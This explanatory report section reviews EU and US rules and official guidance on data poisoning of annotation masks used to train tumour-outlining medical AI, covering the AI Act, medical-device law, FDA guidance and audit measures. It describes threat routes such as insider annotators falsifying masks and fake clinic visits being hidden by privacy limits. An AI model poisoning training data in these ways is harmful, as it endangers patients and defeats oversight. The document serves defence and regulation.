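Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws can hide poisoning because they lead hospitals to avoid large-scale searches for unusual patterns across patients' records. They acknowledge that US and EU law allow some analysis for security and health-care operations, and describe the difficulties as practical rather than absolute legal barriers. Their strongest example is people making fake visits to clinics, which investigators could find only by comparing patients' records. Auditing masks is easier to justify because the auditor needs the scans and the annotators' work but not the patients' full histories.

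An append-only ledger can also conflict with privacy if a hospital has to delete a patient's data. The NSA recognises that organisations sometimes need to delete old material. Hospitals can store scans and masks outside the ledger, so that staff can delete them and leave only the record that they existed. That record may still count as personal data if someone can link it to the patient.

### Binding rules in the EU

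The EU's AI Act will set the most specific legal duties for annotation, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk requirements for products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028. Tumour-outlining software used in treatment will normally count as high-risk, because medical-device law already requires an outside body to assess it.

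Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page includes annotation and labelling among the practices developers must manage. Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Developers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, a description that fits pre-annotation well.

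However, Article 10 does not specify how many people should review a mask, and it does not require test masks to come from a separate source. A developer could follow careful procedures and still test a model on masks with the same consistent error as the training masks.

Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attempts to manipulate training data. Its general cybersecurity duty refers to "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover an annotator with a valid login. The passage on poisoning isn't limited to third parties, so a developer would be unwise to ignore insiders.

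The 2026 amendment lets some products meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. This option probably does not apply to tumour-outlining software, because that law excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation.

Developers will also need written agreements with companies that supply tools, services or processes for a high-risk system. These agreements must give the developer the information and access it needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, and the amendment allows fines for breaking the rule. Annotation vendors are probably covered, so a developer could use the contract to get access to logs and earlier mask versions.

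These duties may not apply to many existing products for years, because the high-risk rules will cover systems on the market before the 2028 date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some used in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A dataset made purely for research is outside the Act, but a company that uses it to train a high-risk medical product must make sure the data meets Article 10.

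The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making medical-device law the main framework for these products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Negotiations were still under way in September 2026, when Germany's TÜV association warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association has an interest in the outcome because some of its members certify medical devices.

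The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including risk management and information security. It does not mention masks or poisoning, but a manufacturer that relies on contractors' masks should treat false ones as a risk, because they can make the finished device unsafe.

### Binding rules and official advice in the US

The FDA's quality rules (21 CFR Part 820) require device manufacturers to control their suppliers and protect the integrity of their records, which gives them good reason to check annotation vendors and log changes to masks. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of internet-connected devices to have plans for finding and fixing security weaknesses and to list the software components in each device. None of these rules specifically requires a company to re-read masks or keep an independent reference set.

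FDA guidance is more detailed but is not legally binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Companies often follow guidance anyway because FDA reviewers may ask for the information it describes.

The most relevant document is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices from development to use, reported in RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. The draft lists data poisoning as a security threat. It also asks companies to describe their annotators' expertise and instructions, how they checked the annotations, and how they kept test data independent of development. These requests come closer to recommending a reference set than the binding rules do.

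The draft was still not final in autumn 2026. The FDA had earlier listed finishing it as a second-tier priority. It has since made it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The NSA's guidance on signatures, ledgers and access controls is also advice. Security agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand wrote it for organisations that use AI, particularly government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends that developers check outside datasets before using them and consider asking suppliers to certify that they know of no compromise in the data. A certificate would not reveal an attack the supplier missed, so developers would still need to re-read some of the masks.

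Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require tests for poisoning before a medical AI product goes on sale. For tumour outlines, a useful requirement would be to report signed surface distances on independently drawn masks, separately for each scanner and tumour type. Regulators would have to decide how large a shift to allow, who would pay for the masks and who would control them.
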